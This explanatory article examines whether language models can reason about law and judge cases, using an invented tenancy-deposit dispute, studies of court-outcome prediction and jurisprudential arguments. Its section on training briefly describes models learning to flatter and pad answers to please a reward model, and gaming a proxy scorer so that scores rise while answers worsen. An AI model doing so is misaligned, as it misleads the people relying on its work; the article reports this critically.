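# The limits of language models in legal reasoning and judging

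## How judges reason, how language models work, and what can be automated

Legal reasoning is how judges and lawyers use the facts of a dispute and the law of a place to conclude who should win and why. Computer scientists have tried to automate parts of it since the 1980s. Most current attempts use large language models, which engineers first train to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. The models belong to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language. Lawyers use them to search for cases and write arguments, and some judges now consult them. Scholars in law, linguistics, philosophy and computer science disagree about whether the output counts as legal reasoning and how far a court may rely on it.

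A judge performs several tasks in one case, and a language model may be able to do some of them but not others. A small invented dispute helps to distinguish these tasks.

### A dispute over a deposit

In an invented case, a tenant leaves a rented flat after four years. The landlord keeps $900 of her $1,500 deposit to sand and varnish a wooden floor, and she sues for the money. Under the local statute, also invented, a landlord must return the deposit "within 30 days after the tenancy ends, less the reasonable cost of repairing damage beyond ordinary wear".

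The judge has to find out what happened. The tenant admits that the wheels of her desk chair scored the floor, but she swears that one deep gouge by the door was there when she moved in. The landlord swears it was not, and nobody took photographs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in most cases the parties agree about the law but dispute who did what. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that a judge has a duty to decide even when evidence is lacking, and that rules on the burden of proof settle who loses when a fact stays unproven. Suppose the burden lies on the landlord, since he wants to keep the money. If the judge cannot tell when the gouge appeared, the landlord loses on that point. To apply such a rule, a judge must estimate how uncertain she is, and the standard of proof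 depends on the type of case. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Searching for the word "deposit" is not enough to find the law that applies. If the legislature has amended the statute, the judge normally needs the version in force when the events happened. A special law on residential tenancies displaces the general law of contract, and a constitution outranks both. The choice of statute also depends on the facts. If the tenant had run a shop from the flat, a different one might govern.

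The deposit statute contains both a rule and a standard. The rule, "within 30 days", fixes the result in advance, as a speed limit does, while the standard, "reasonable cost", leaves it to judgment. Legislators often choose words like "reasonable" and "fair" on purpose, to give courts discretion. Applying the 30-day rule is arithmetic, but the law also determines how the days are counted. In Germany, according to *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), the count starts on the day after the event, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day.

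"Ordinary wear" is harder to interpret. Judges commonly begin with ordinary meaning, which is what the words mean to an ordinary speaker. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1961 that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt" around it. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but leaves doubt about bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial. Varnish faded under a window is surely ordinary wear and a hole burned through the boards surely is not, but the marks from four years of chair wheels fall somewhere in between.

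Suppose, though, that an appeal court ruled three years ago that dents from the feet of a heavy sofa were ordinary wear, because people who rent a home must be free to furnish it. That ruling is a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts must or should follow. In a common law system, such as those of England and the United States, judges' decisions make and change the law, and a lower court must follow the sofa ruling even if it thinks the appeal court got the law wrong. The civil law systems of continental Europe ("civil" here does not mean "non-criminal") have no formal rule making precedents binding, but Linna and Linna note that a consistent line of rulings from the higher courts is still highly persuasive.

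Following a precedent requires judgment. Only the ratio decidendi, the proposition of law on which the decision rests, binds later courts. Other remarks, known as obiter dicta, do not, and judges rarely mark which is which. The ratio can also be read at several levels of generality. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her without any contract between them. That ruling could be read as covering only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Even when a ruling plainly applies, a later court may "distinguish" it by pointing to a new fact and laying down a narrower rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the narrower rule must keep every factor in the old one and still support the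 result of the old case.

Fairness requires the judge to give each side a chance to answer the other's evidence and arguments. The tenant's lawyer says that a desk and chair are furniture, and that sitting at a desk is part of living in a flat. The landlord's lawyer distinguishes the sofa ruling by arguing that a sofa has to stand on the floor, whereas a cheap mat would have stopped the chair's wheels from marking the floor. Both arguments are reasonable, so this is a hard case, meaning one on which competent lawyers disagree about the right answer.

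Legal theorists have long disagreed about what settles a hard case. Formalists think judges decide by applying rules, while realists think fairness, policy and circumstance also influence them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the American realists held that legitimate legal reasons do not single out one outcome in most litigated cases, and most of them explained decisions by factors such as judgments of fairness or commercial custom. Leiter (1997), in *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence*, finds that they all claimed judges respond primarily to the facts. In a dispute over a damaged floor, for example, a realist would want to know whether the landlord had been planning to redo it anyway. Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, held that the law does determine an answer, and that judges reach it by interpreting legal practice in light of the values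 that justify it.

This disagreement affects how language models can be tested, because any test needs an answer to compare the model's ruling against. Someone who thinks the law determines a result can mark a model's ruling in a hard case right or wrong. A realist can check only whether the ruling falls within the range that legal reasons allow, or whether it matches what judges tend to do.

Finally, the judge writes a judgment, which contains the decision and the reasons for it. In the common law, it typically sets out the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question and the result. The reasons let the losing side and an appeal court check each step, and they shape later cases. To explain how they do so, Heydari and Leowald use the philosopher John Horty's account, which treats a body of precedent as a ranking of reasons. If the judge finds for the tenant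 because normal use of a home outweighs the ease of preventing the marks, a later court weighing the same two reasons, perhaps in a case about an exercise bike, must rank them the same way. If a tenant needed a wheelchair, that would be a reason no court has yet ranked, so the court could decide for either side, and its decision would extend the ranking.

### How engineers build a language model

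A language model starts as a predictor of text. Engineers take a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and run it over an enormous body of writing cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on the later stages of training, stresses that the model at this stage continues text and does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question often follows another in its training text.

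The next stage is instruction training. Engineers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to give a higher probability to each token that the human or machine demonstrator wrote. The model learns to imitate the form of a good answer. For example, a model trained on enough well-organised memos about tenancy disputes will write them in the same way. Verma sees a limit to this method, since a perfect imitator only equals its demonstrator, and no set of examples can cover every situation that calls for judgment. Many developers add a round of preference tuning, in which people choose between pairs of answers and the model shifts toward the answers they prefer. Often a second, smaller network replaces the people by predicting their choices. This stage made chat assistants helpful and polite, but the smaller network can also give high scores to padding and flattery.

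In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model produces several complete attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The program compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics and runs tests in software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as working without human feedback. Because nobody has to demonstrate a solution, the model can find strategies that appear in no example. The method's weak point is the scoring program, because if it checks a proxy for the real goal, training will favour answers that satisfy the proxy, and the scores will keep rising while the answers get worse.

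A program can seldom score legal answers, and Heydari and Leowald regard this as the deeper obstacle to autonomous legal reasoning by machine. A program can check whether the landlord missed the 30-day deadline, but not whether chair marks are ordinary wear. *Unilaw-R1* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to a legal model, uses two substitutes: exam-style questions with an answer key, and a language model that scores responses for logical consistency and legal validity. Exam questions supply a reward only where an examiner was sure of the answer, so they leave out most hard cases. A scoring model can cover more cases, but it reintroduces a grader that a fluent wrong answer can fool. Past judgments could also serve as an answer key, but a model rewarded for matching them learns what courts did, whether or not the courts were right.

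Heydari and Leowald propose another approach, in which a language model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language and a small, separate checking program supplies the score. For deadlines and tax sums, the checker could certify that the result follows from the rules as translated, though the translation itself might be wrong. For a question like what counts as ordinary wear, it could certify only that the argument addresses every required point in the right order, with valid links between the steps. Heydari and Leowald expect more of the law to become certifiable as precedent settles open questions. That is plausible for settled areas, although a lawyer who distinguishes a precedent is trying to reopen such a question. Their paper presents a design but does not test it against existing systems.

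Philosophers dispute whether a system trained in any of these ways reasons at all.

### Rules written by hand

In the older approach to AI and law, people read the law and wrote it out as instructions for a computer, with no training stage. Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, call this "law-as-code". In the best-known early example, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues turned part of the United Kingdom's citizenship statute into a program of nested if-then rules. A user entered facts such as length of residence, and the program derived whether the person qualified.

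The main difficulty was vague terms such as "good character" in the Act, which officials can interpret differently. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, the program asked the user whether the term applied instead of interpreting it. It also treated anything it could not establish as false, which is acceptable where a statute lists every case it covers. A similar program for the deposit dispute would calculate the deadline correctly, but the judge would still have to decide whether the marks were ordinary wear, the question she wanted help with.

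Through the 1980s other researchers built legal "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew. Leith, an early critic, looked back in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010) and judged that the programme had failed. Hand-written rules survived where law is mostly calculation, as in tax software, and they have also improved. Catala, a programming language for statutes, follows the way legislators write, with a general rule first and exceptions after. It reports a conflict when two exceptions apply at once and a gap when nothing applies, so that a person can look at the text again. Formalising the French family benefits rules in Catala exposed an error in the official software.

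Language models have roughly the opposite strengths. A model can take the tenant's story in her own words and give an opinion on the chair marks without anyone first defining "wear". But nobody can read the rule it applied, as a lawyer could with the nationality program. Its answer may also change when the user rephrases or repeats the question.

### Four uses that the debate runs together

People who argue about "AI judges" may mean any of four uses, and an objection that rules out one use may not apply to another.

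Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a case's outcome from a text describing its facts. *Will AI transform law?*, an essay from the early years of chatbots, suggests that lawyers could use such predictions to plan a strategy, and businesses to assess the risk of a lawsuit. The relevant objections to these uses concern accuracy and honest testing. It hardly matters if the forecast rests on patterns that no judge could lawfully cite, because someone using it, such as a tenant deciding whether to sue, needs to know the odds of winning.

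Advising a judge is different because the advice becomes part of the reasons for the decision. A judge might ask a model which precedents deal with damaged floors, or what "ordinary wear" means; scholars call the latter use generative interpretation. Fabricated citations, which refer to cases that do not exist, do real damage here, as do answers that depend on how the judge phrased the question. Undisclosed advice also undermines the parties' right to be heard, since they cannot reply to it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) concludes that a judge who consults a model on her own initiative must tell the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings she intends to use, or send the question to a neutral expert.

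When a model drafts the judgment, the main worry becomes whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they state what actually produced the decision. If the judge has already decided and a model then writes the justification, the text may be persuasive but omit her actual reasons. In a common law system, later courts will also argue over the text's wording. If the model drafts before she decides, the danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Generative Gap Filling* expressly declines to recommend using models to draft judgments and warns that its evidence would not support doing so.

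Deciding means that the model's output settles who gets the $900. Errors and unfaithful reasons count against this use too. Other objections would remain even if the model were more accurate, because they concern who is accountable for the result and whether a machine has the authority to impose it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests models on Korean court materials, treats the step from assisting a judge to replacing one as a separate risk. It connects that step with the European Union's AI Act, which classifies systems that apply the law to concrete facts as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Linna and Linna do not rule out letting AI manage repetitive small claims filed on digital forms, provided the parties can appeal to a human judge. The deposit dispute might be small enough to qualify, though perhaps too difficult.

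In practice, one use can turn into another. A forecast of how the appeal court would rule becomes advice once the trial judge reads it. A judge who signs a draft without reading it has left the decision to the model, however the court's policy classifies the tool.

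## Predicting how courts rule

Legal judgment prediction is much older than language models. Cui, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, trace it to the 1950s, when researchers fitted a statistical formula to 14 US Supreme Court cases on the right to a lawyer and tested it on 14 others. The formula used a list of 26 factual elements, whereas today's systems take the text of a case as input. Prediction is now the most common task in the legal NLP papers that Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *The Law and NLP*.

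### From a published judgment to a score

Researchers nearly always work from published judgments, because claim forms, evidence and the parties' written arguments are rarely public. They remove the result and usually the court's reasons from each judgment, and give the model the facts. Some also drop cases that are awkward to label. For example, several of the Chinese criminal datasets surveyed by Cui and colleagues leave out every case with more than one defendant or charge.

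The model's output depends on the court. For a human rights court, it is usually "violation" or "no violation". For a criminal court, it may be the charge, the relevant articles of the criminal code or the length of the prison term. For a civil court, it may be whether the judge grants the claim in full, in part or not at all. In the deposit dispute, the input would be a paragraph or two about the floor and the desk chair, and the output would be "tenant wins" or "landlord wins".

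To score the model, researchers hold back some cases during training and compare its outputs with what the courts decided in them. Accuracy is the share it gets right. The other common measure, F1, looks at one outcome at a time. Suppose a court decides 1,000 appeals about deposits, allowing 100 and dismissing 900, and a model labels 120 of them "allowed", 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "allowed" labels that are right, is 60/120, or 0.5. Its recall, the share of the allowed appeals that it found, is 60/100, or 0.6. F1 combines the two:

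F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. If 10% of appeals were allowed, a model that labelled every appeal "allowed" would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.1, and its F1 would be 0.18. When there are several outcomes, researchers average the F1 scores for each outcome. Macro-F1 counts each outcome equally, however rare it is, while a weighted average counts common outcomes more.

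### Two early results

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) made the field widely known. The court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers took 584 of its judgments on torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would score 50%, and removed the section of each judgment that announced the result.

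Their method was simple by current standards. They counted the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases, ignoring grammar and word order, and grouped phrases that occur in similar contexts into 30 "topics". A classifier then learned how strongly each feature counted for or against a violation. The researchers divided the cases into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The classifier was 76% accurate using only the court's account of the circumstances of the case, and 79% accurate when it also used the topics. It was only 62% accurate using the section on legal arguments, but many of the judgments had no such section.

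Aletras and colleagues took the fact that the facts of a case predicted its outcome well as some support for the legal realists. But predictions from the procedure section, which contains general details such as the applicant's name, country of origin and route through the domestic courts, were also 73% accurate. Most of the predictive power was therefore available without any account of what the state had done to the applicant.

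A year later, Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, reported a far higher score on 126,865 rulings of the French Court of Cassation, which mostly either rejects an appeal or quashes the lower court's judgment. Their combination of classifiers used single words and word pairs, and reached an average F1 of 98.6% over six possible outcomes and 95.8% over eight finer ones. Always answering "rejected" would have been right only about 54% of the time, so the frequency of rejections does not explain these scores.

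The wording of the texts is a more likely explanation for the high score. Şulea and colleagues deleted the name of the outcome from each text to imitate the draft description a lawyer might have before a hearing. They then noticed that verb forms such as *casse* ("quashes") remained, and deleted those too. Even then, a few of the most informative words were clearly related to the outcome, and the researchers left further analysis to someone with expertise in French law. The rest of each text was still the court's own finished account. The high score is itself suspicious, because if lawyers could foresee nearly every result from a draft description, clients would probably not pay for so many appeals that fail.

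### Facts written after the decision

A judge already knows who won when she writes up the facts. If she found for the tenant, she might write that the landlord "produced no photographs and could not say when the gouge appeared". If she found for the landlord, she might write that the tenant "accepted that a mat would have prevented the marks". Both statements could be true of the same case. Neither states the result, but most readers could guess it from whichever one she included.

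Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare the 2016 study to "predicting" whether a judge ate cereal yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the plate at the time. Aletras and colleagues had raised the problem themselves. They used judgments only because they had no access to the parties' applications, and they gave reasons to think the problem was limited: the Strasbourg court mostly takes its facts from domestic courts, it has to present them neutrally, and the parties rarely dispute them. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that a court can still select the facts that favour its conclusion and omit the others, and that nobody had measured how much this matters. Their argument is stronger, since a summary can be accurate and undisputed and still favour one side.

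Medvedeva and McBride argued in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023) that relatively few studies in the field predict future judgments in a strict sense. A model that finds the result in a complete judgment is doing outcome identification. If researchers remove the result but leave text written after the decision, the model is sorting past cases by outcome. Only a model limited to information available before the ruling is forecasting, which is what a tenant deciding whether to sue would need. In *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) finds that research on the topic has grown rapidly since large language models arrived, but much of it still relies on facts available only after the decision. One of her examples is a widely used collection of Indian judgments. She extends the criticism to models that offer explanations with their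 predictions, because the results they explain are not real predictions.

Some direct evidence suggests that the source of the text affects how well models predict rulings. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on documents from the Strasbourg court that predated its judgments, and performance fell. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out two possible causes of the drop. The earlier documents do not reveal the outcome, but they may also lack legitimate information that reached the court later.

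The way researchers divide their data can also give a model information from the future. Both early studies assigned cases to the training and test sets regardless of date, so a model could learn from rulings of 2010 and then "predict" one from 1995. Suppose the appeal court's ruling that sofa dents are ordinary wear changed how trial judges treat damaged floors. A model trained partly on later cases would learn that change and apply it to cases from before the ruling, which no lawyer at the time could have done. The language of judgments also changes over time. In a separate experiment, Şulea and colleagues removed all digits from the French rulings and could still assign them to the right period, usually a decade, with an F1 of 87%. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones avoids the problem and is closer to what a lawyer has to do.

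### When one outcome dominates

The base rate is how often each outcome occurs. When one outcome is much more common than the others, a useless model can look good. The court dismissed 900 of the 1,000 deposit appeals. The table compares the model described earlier with a program that prints "dismissed" for every appeal without reading it.

| | Always "dismissed" | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed appeals labelled correctly (of 900) | 900 | 840 |
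| Allowed appeals labelled correctly (of 100) | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for "dismissed" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for "allowed" | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

A model can have the same accuracy as a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome, even though only the model would be useful to someone with a good appeal. Macro-F1 distinguishes the two. A paper that reports only accuracy should at least include the baseline's accuracy as well.

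According to *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions has been below 0.1% since 2010, because prosecutors drop most doubtful cases before trial. A model trained on trial judgments therefore has almost no examples of innocent defendants. Lu and colleagues instead collected 4,630 decisions by prosecutors and asked models to choose between prosecution and three grounds for dropping a case: too little evidence, no criminal liability, or a minor offence that the prosecutor may excuse. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, mostly answered "prosecute". It was right in 84% of cases, but its macro-F1 was only 0.30, and its F1 for cases with too little evidence was 0.02.

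Larger models did better, but they also struggled. Five leading ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.12 to 0.18 lower in macro-F1 on this task than on the usual one of predicting the charge. The two tasks have different labels, so the size of the gap means little by itself. It is more informative that the models did much worse on the cases that call for the most legal judgment. The best F1 was 0.93 for prosecution, but only 0.61 for cases without criminal liability and 0.58 for those the prosecutor may excuse. Experts had removed wording that gave the answer away, such as a remark that the evidence was "sufficient", but the facts still came from the documents that announced the decisions.

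### Taking the clues away

If researchers cannot get documents written before the ruling, they can try to remove clues to the outcome from later ones. Watson and colleagues tested how well this works on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. Their prediction models received a short summary of the facts and a few words describing the claim. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome, but human annotators still found clues to it in about a quarter of the test claims. The prediction models did better on those claims.

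The researchers then went through the 5,000 three-word phrases their simplest model relied on and picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A model trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than PhD students specialising in employment law who had read the full summaries. When the researchers deleted those phrases and trained a new model on what was left, macro-F1 hardly fell.

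Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit clues when they are present but can find legitimate signals when they are not, so published judgments remain usable after careful auditing. That may be too optimistic. A language model had chosen the 200 phrases, and when a law professor labeled a sample of 30, the professor's labels matched the model's only 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. A PhD candidate's labels matched 67% of the time. Deleting the phrases therefore probably left many clues in place, and the new model may have scored well by using them. The experiment shows clearly that clues can be enough to produce a high score, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining score reflects anything a lawyer could have known in advance.

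### Tests of current language models

A large language model can also get the answer without predicting it, because its training text may include the judgments that researchers use as a test, along with news reports and commentary about them. In early experiments, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found that models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially the famous ones.

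One way to check for this is to disguise the cases. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced the names and citations in each passage with invented ones and left the legal content unchanged. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) did the same with newer models. Each question showed a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model had to pick that case's holding, meaning what the court decided on the legal point, from five options. Given only the citation, the four models chose correctly between 42% and 71% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so they had clearly learned about many of these cases in training. Yet disguising the names and citations in the full passage lowered their accuracy by at most about two percentage points, which suggests they did not need to recognise the cases to answer correctly.

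That is reassuring for identifying holdings, but predicting who wins is a different task. Changing the names also does little to disguise a case with memorable facts. Donoghue v Stevenson, for example, is recognisable from the snail in the ginger beer.

A safer approach is to test a model on cases decided after its training ended. Raina and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5.4 and recent Strasbourg judgments on freedom of expression, though about half of the 30 cases they collected could still have fallen within the training period. They tried three sets of instructions, one of which spelled out the court's own four-step test, and scored the results on 22 cases. The model was right 82% of the time with minimal guidance and 77% with each of the two fuller versions. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have matched the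 fuller versions and got one fewer case right than the minimal one. Law students' assessments of the model's reasoning had almost no relation to whether its predictions were right. The study found no sign that the model could predict rulings, though it had too few cases to rule out a modest ability.

The model in that study still received the facts as the court had written them, and the models in the British and Chinese studies received facts taken from the decision documents. None of the three studies shows how well a current language model predicts rulings from the material the parties have beforehand. To measure this, researchers would need to test the same model twice on the same recent cases, first with the parties' filings and then with the court's account, and compare the scores.

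### Judges as weather

Pasquale and Cashwell would object to software that predicts rulings even if its data were better. They call the approach a "jurisprudence of behaviorism" after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour as a response to stimuli. Forecasters can predict a storm's path from records of 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. Prediction software, they argue, similarly models a judge as something that turns briefs into rulings, and leaves out the meaning of the arguments and the attempt to persuade. It therefore cannot settle whether realists or formalists are right about judging. They add that the 2016 data favoured realism from the start, because the court's database leaves out most of the applications that fail on procedural rules, which are the cases that law alone decides.

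The classifier's 79% accuracy was measured on cases it had not seen in training, and a pure coincidence would not usually carry over to new cases. This weakens the critics' suggestion that, with enough variables, even the size of judges' shirt buttons might "predict" rulings. Their complaint about word counts that ignore grammar also applies less well to modern language models, which take account of word order and context. Their point about judges as storms still holds, because it concerns what a forecast leaves out, however accurate it is.

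The classic argument for treating law as prediction comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his readers to take the view of a bad man, who cares nothing for principles and only wants to know what the courts will do to him. He expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". On this view, a program that forecasts rulings well gives people much of what they want from a lawyer.

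The reply works for clients such as the tenant, but not for the judge. A judge cannot work out what the law requires by predicting her own decision, and a prediction of what her colleagues would do does not by itself give her a reason to do the same. Holmes's theory therefore supports prediction mainly as a service to people who come before a court.

Predicting rulings is most clearly useful for litigation strategy. Legal Futures' *The robot judge* describes a statistical model from 2004 that correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court outcomes, compared with 59% for leading academics. Mahari and colleagues, who are sceptical of most judgment prediction, accept that simulating the habits of a particular judge or court could help people plan a lawsuit. Pasquale and Cashwell worry that richer litigants will buy better forecasts. They want all parties to have access to such tools, and they want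 anyone who uses one during a case to tell the judge and the other side.

Using predictions for triage, or deciding which cases a court should deal with first, is more doubtful. Aletras and colleagues proposed that the Strasbourg court could use them to bring forward likely violations and reduce its delays. The court did need a way to sort applications. In 2015 it rejected or struck out about 83,700 and gave 891 judgments on the merits. But the researchers trained their classifier only on cases from the court's published database, half of them violations. Suppose it were equally good at recognising both kinds of case, and the court ran it on 1,000 new applications, 100 of them real violations. At 79% accuracy it would find 79 of the violations but also flag 189 of the other 900 applications, so fewer than a third of those brought forward would be real violations. Applicants in the 21 cases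 it missed would wait longer than they do now.

A case could also get its place in the queue for indefensible reasons. The words "son" and "russian" were among those that counted most towards a violation of private and family life in the 2016 study. Pasquale and Cashwell note that a court relying on such words might put sons before daughters and Russians before Poles, even though each applicant has a right to a hearing on the merits of her own case.

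Prediction may be more useful for studying judges. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) uses 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate to test whether the outcome depends on the judge. If it does, that is worth knowing even if the model is useless for forecasting. Such studies need care because judges may receive different kinds of cases, and each judge writes the facts in her own way. Lawyers could also use a model that reveals a bias against some group of claimants to decide which clients to turn away, and Pasquale and Cashwell fear that good claims would then never reach a court.

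## Whether predicting text can amount to legal reasoning

A program can forecast rulings usefully without doing anything like legal reasoning. Advice to a judge is different because she may adopt it as a reason for her decision. Some legal scholars hold that a language model cannot reason about law at all, however good its text looks. McBride argued this in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, when GPT-4 was new. A model learns statistical patterns from its training data and uses them to generate text. In McBride's view, nothing in this process corresponds to studying the facts, looking up the law or reflecting on what would be just, so neither a correct answer nor a neat series of steps is evidence of reasoning.

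Part of this is out of date, since a model connected to a legal database looks up the law. The rest does not follow from the description alone. A judge's brain can also be described without mentioning justice, as cells exchanging electrical signals, and nobody concludes from this that judges do not reason. A critic has to show either that language models fail at tasks that need reasoning or that law requires something no such system could have.

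### Early failures at applying rules

*Natural Language Processing in Legal Tech* (2023), a chapter in a book edited by David Freeman Engstrom, explains why learning patterns from text is enough for some legal rules but not others. Suppose every road had a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. A program trained on enough speeding ticket disputes would learn that drivers recorded at 60 lose and drivers recorded at 30 win, and would predict well without being told the rule. Negligence is harder because people can be careless in endless ways, and no collection of past cases contains them all. To handle a new kind of carelessness, a program would have to extract the legal concepts from the texts and work out how they relate.

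The chapter illustrates the problem with a small test of GPT-3. Asked whether courts enforce clauses that fix damages in advance, GPT-3 answered correctly that they generally do, unless the sum is exorbitant or unconscionable. It then received a contract for a Toyota Corolla under which the seller owed $1 million for late delivery, and it awarded the buyer the full amount. In a last attempt, the prompt included the rule and described the sum as exorbitant. GPT-3 awarded the money again, on the ground that the parties had set the price themselves. The chapter also cites an experiment in which adding the text of the tax statutes did not help a model work out how much tax someone owed. It concludes that progress in NLP had barely helped with legal reasoning, and that more sophisticated models did little better.

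Two of the chapter's reasons no longer hold. It attributed the failures to training by next-word prediction, which captures the information in word order and frequency. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to existing text. The chapter also reported that language models could not handle very long documents, but researchers now give them a Supreme Court majority opinion and the dissent together. GPT-3 did make these mistakes, but they are not evidence about every system that starts as a predictor of text.

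### Mathematical proofs and hard cases

Results in mathematics have since refuted the general claim that a system built on text prediction cannot reason. In 2026, AI models that began as text predictors proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and computer programs checked the proofs step by step. The models could not have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had found them before. If the models did not understand what they proved, as a critic can still argue, then understanding in that sense is not necessary for reaching a new and correct conclusion from known premises.

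The same critic might say that reinforcement learning has turned these models into something other than text predictors. That is a fair point about the name, but it also means that "it only predicts text" is a poor description of the systems lawyers now use.

The proofs do not settle the legal question, because no program can check the answer to a hard case the way Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms. In the deposit dispute, both lawyers would agree that the landlord cannot charge for the chair marks if they are ordinary wear, but they disagree about whether the marks are ordinary wear. The checking program that Heydari and Leowald propose could at most certify that an argument for that premise has the right form. A model may therefore have had a lot of practice at deriving conclusions but very little, with reliable feedback, at choosing between two reasonable readings of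 "ordinary wear". The first skill might carry over to the second, but only tests on legal questions can show whether it does.

Judges also have to rule even when the law is unclear, whereas mathematicians can leave a conjecture open for fifty years. Judges have to settle facts too, such as when the gouge by the door appeared. Linna and Linna point out that training a model on legal texts does not help it establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time.

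### Lawyers also recombine texts

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they rearrange what people have already written. In an essay addressed to lawyers, Rinker warns that this can sound like "a job description for the legal profession". Law students read old decisions, extract rules and rearrange them around new facts. Advocates borrow the language of judges, apply it to a client's story and sometimes predict what the judge will say next. Rinker argues that work derived from existing texts need not be empty, since almost all human culture derives from something earlier. He does not claim that brains and models work alike.

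Others have reached a similar view through Holmes. In *On the path to AI*, Grant and Wischik (2020) compare machine learning to his legal philosophy. Aytekin's *Deconstructing the Dichotomy* draws on Holmes and on their book to challenge the philosopher Gerald Postema's strict distinction between human and computational reasoning.

The reply answers the complaint about originality, which fits law poorly because judges are supposed to rely on earlier texts. But law students learn which texts have authority as well as how to recombine them. McBride objects that training data has no such hierarchy, since a constitutional ruling and a blog post are both just text. The objection is weaker than it looks, because legal texts contain many statements about which court binds which, and a model can learn from those. Researchers can test whether it then gives the ruling more weight than the blog post.

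Rinker also cites the legal scholar Edward Levi, who described legal reasoning as finding similarities between cases and applying the rule implicit in them. For a lawyer or a model, the main legal work is deciding which similarities matter, and therefore whether the desk chair is relevantly like the sofa.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a model's inner process matters even if the model does legal work well. Language models are good at writing JavaScript, but people value code for what it does, so a program that runs is good whatever produced it. A legal argument has no equivalent test, and the paper holds that experiments have shown only that models can produce persuasive, law-like prose without legal reasoning. This is a sound warning about any single persuasive answer, but it has less force against a pattern of answers. Suppose a model changed its ruling whenever researchers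 changed a legally relevant fact, and kept it when they changed a party's name or the order of the arguments. "Mere imitation" would then explain very little, because the model would be responding to the same features of a case that a careful judge responds to.

### Treating a rule as a reason

Hart's *The Concept of Law* contains a well-known account of what it means to follow a rule. People in a group may share a habit, such as going to the cinema on Saturdays, without minding when somebody stays at home. But if the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, its members think that a man who keeps his hat on has done something wrong and that criticism of him is justified. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who merely records how often hats come off takes an external point of view, as does Holmes's bad man.

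Critics of language models can build an argument on this distinction:

1. To reason as a judge is to treat legal rules as reasons for a decision, which requires the internal point of view.
2. A language model reproduces patterns in what people have written about rules, and it does not accept any of them.
3. Therefore a language model does not reason as a judge does, even when it reaches the same result.

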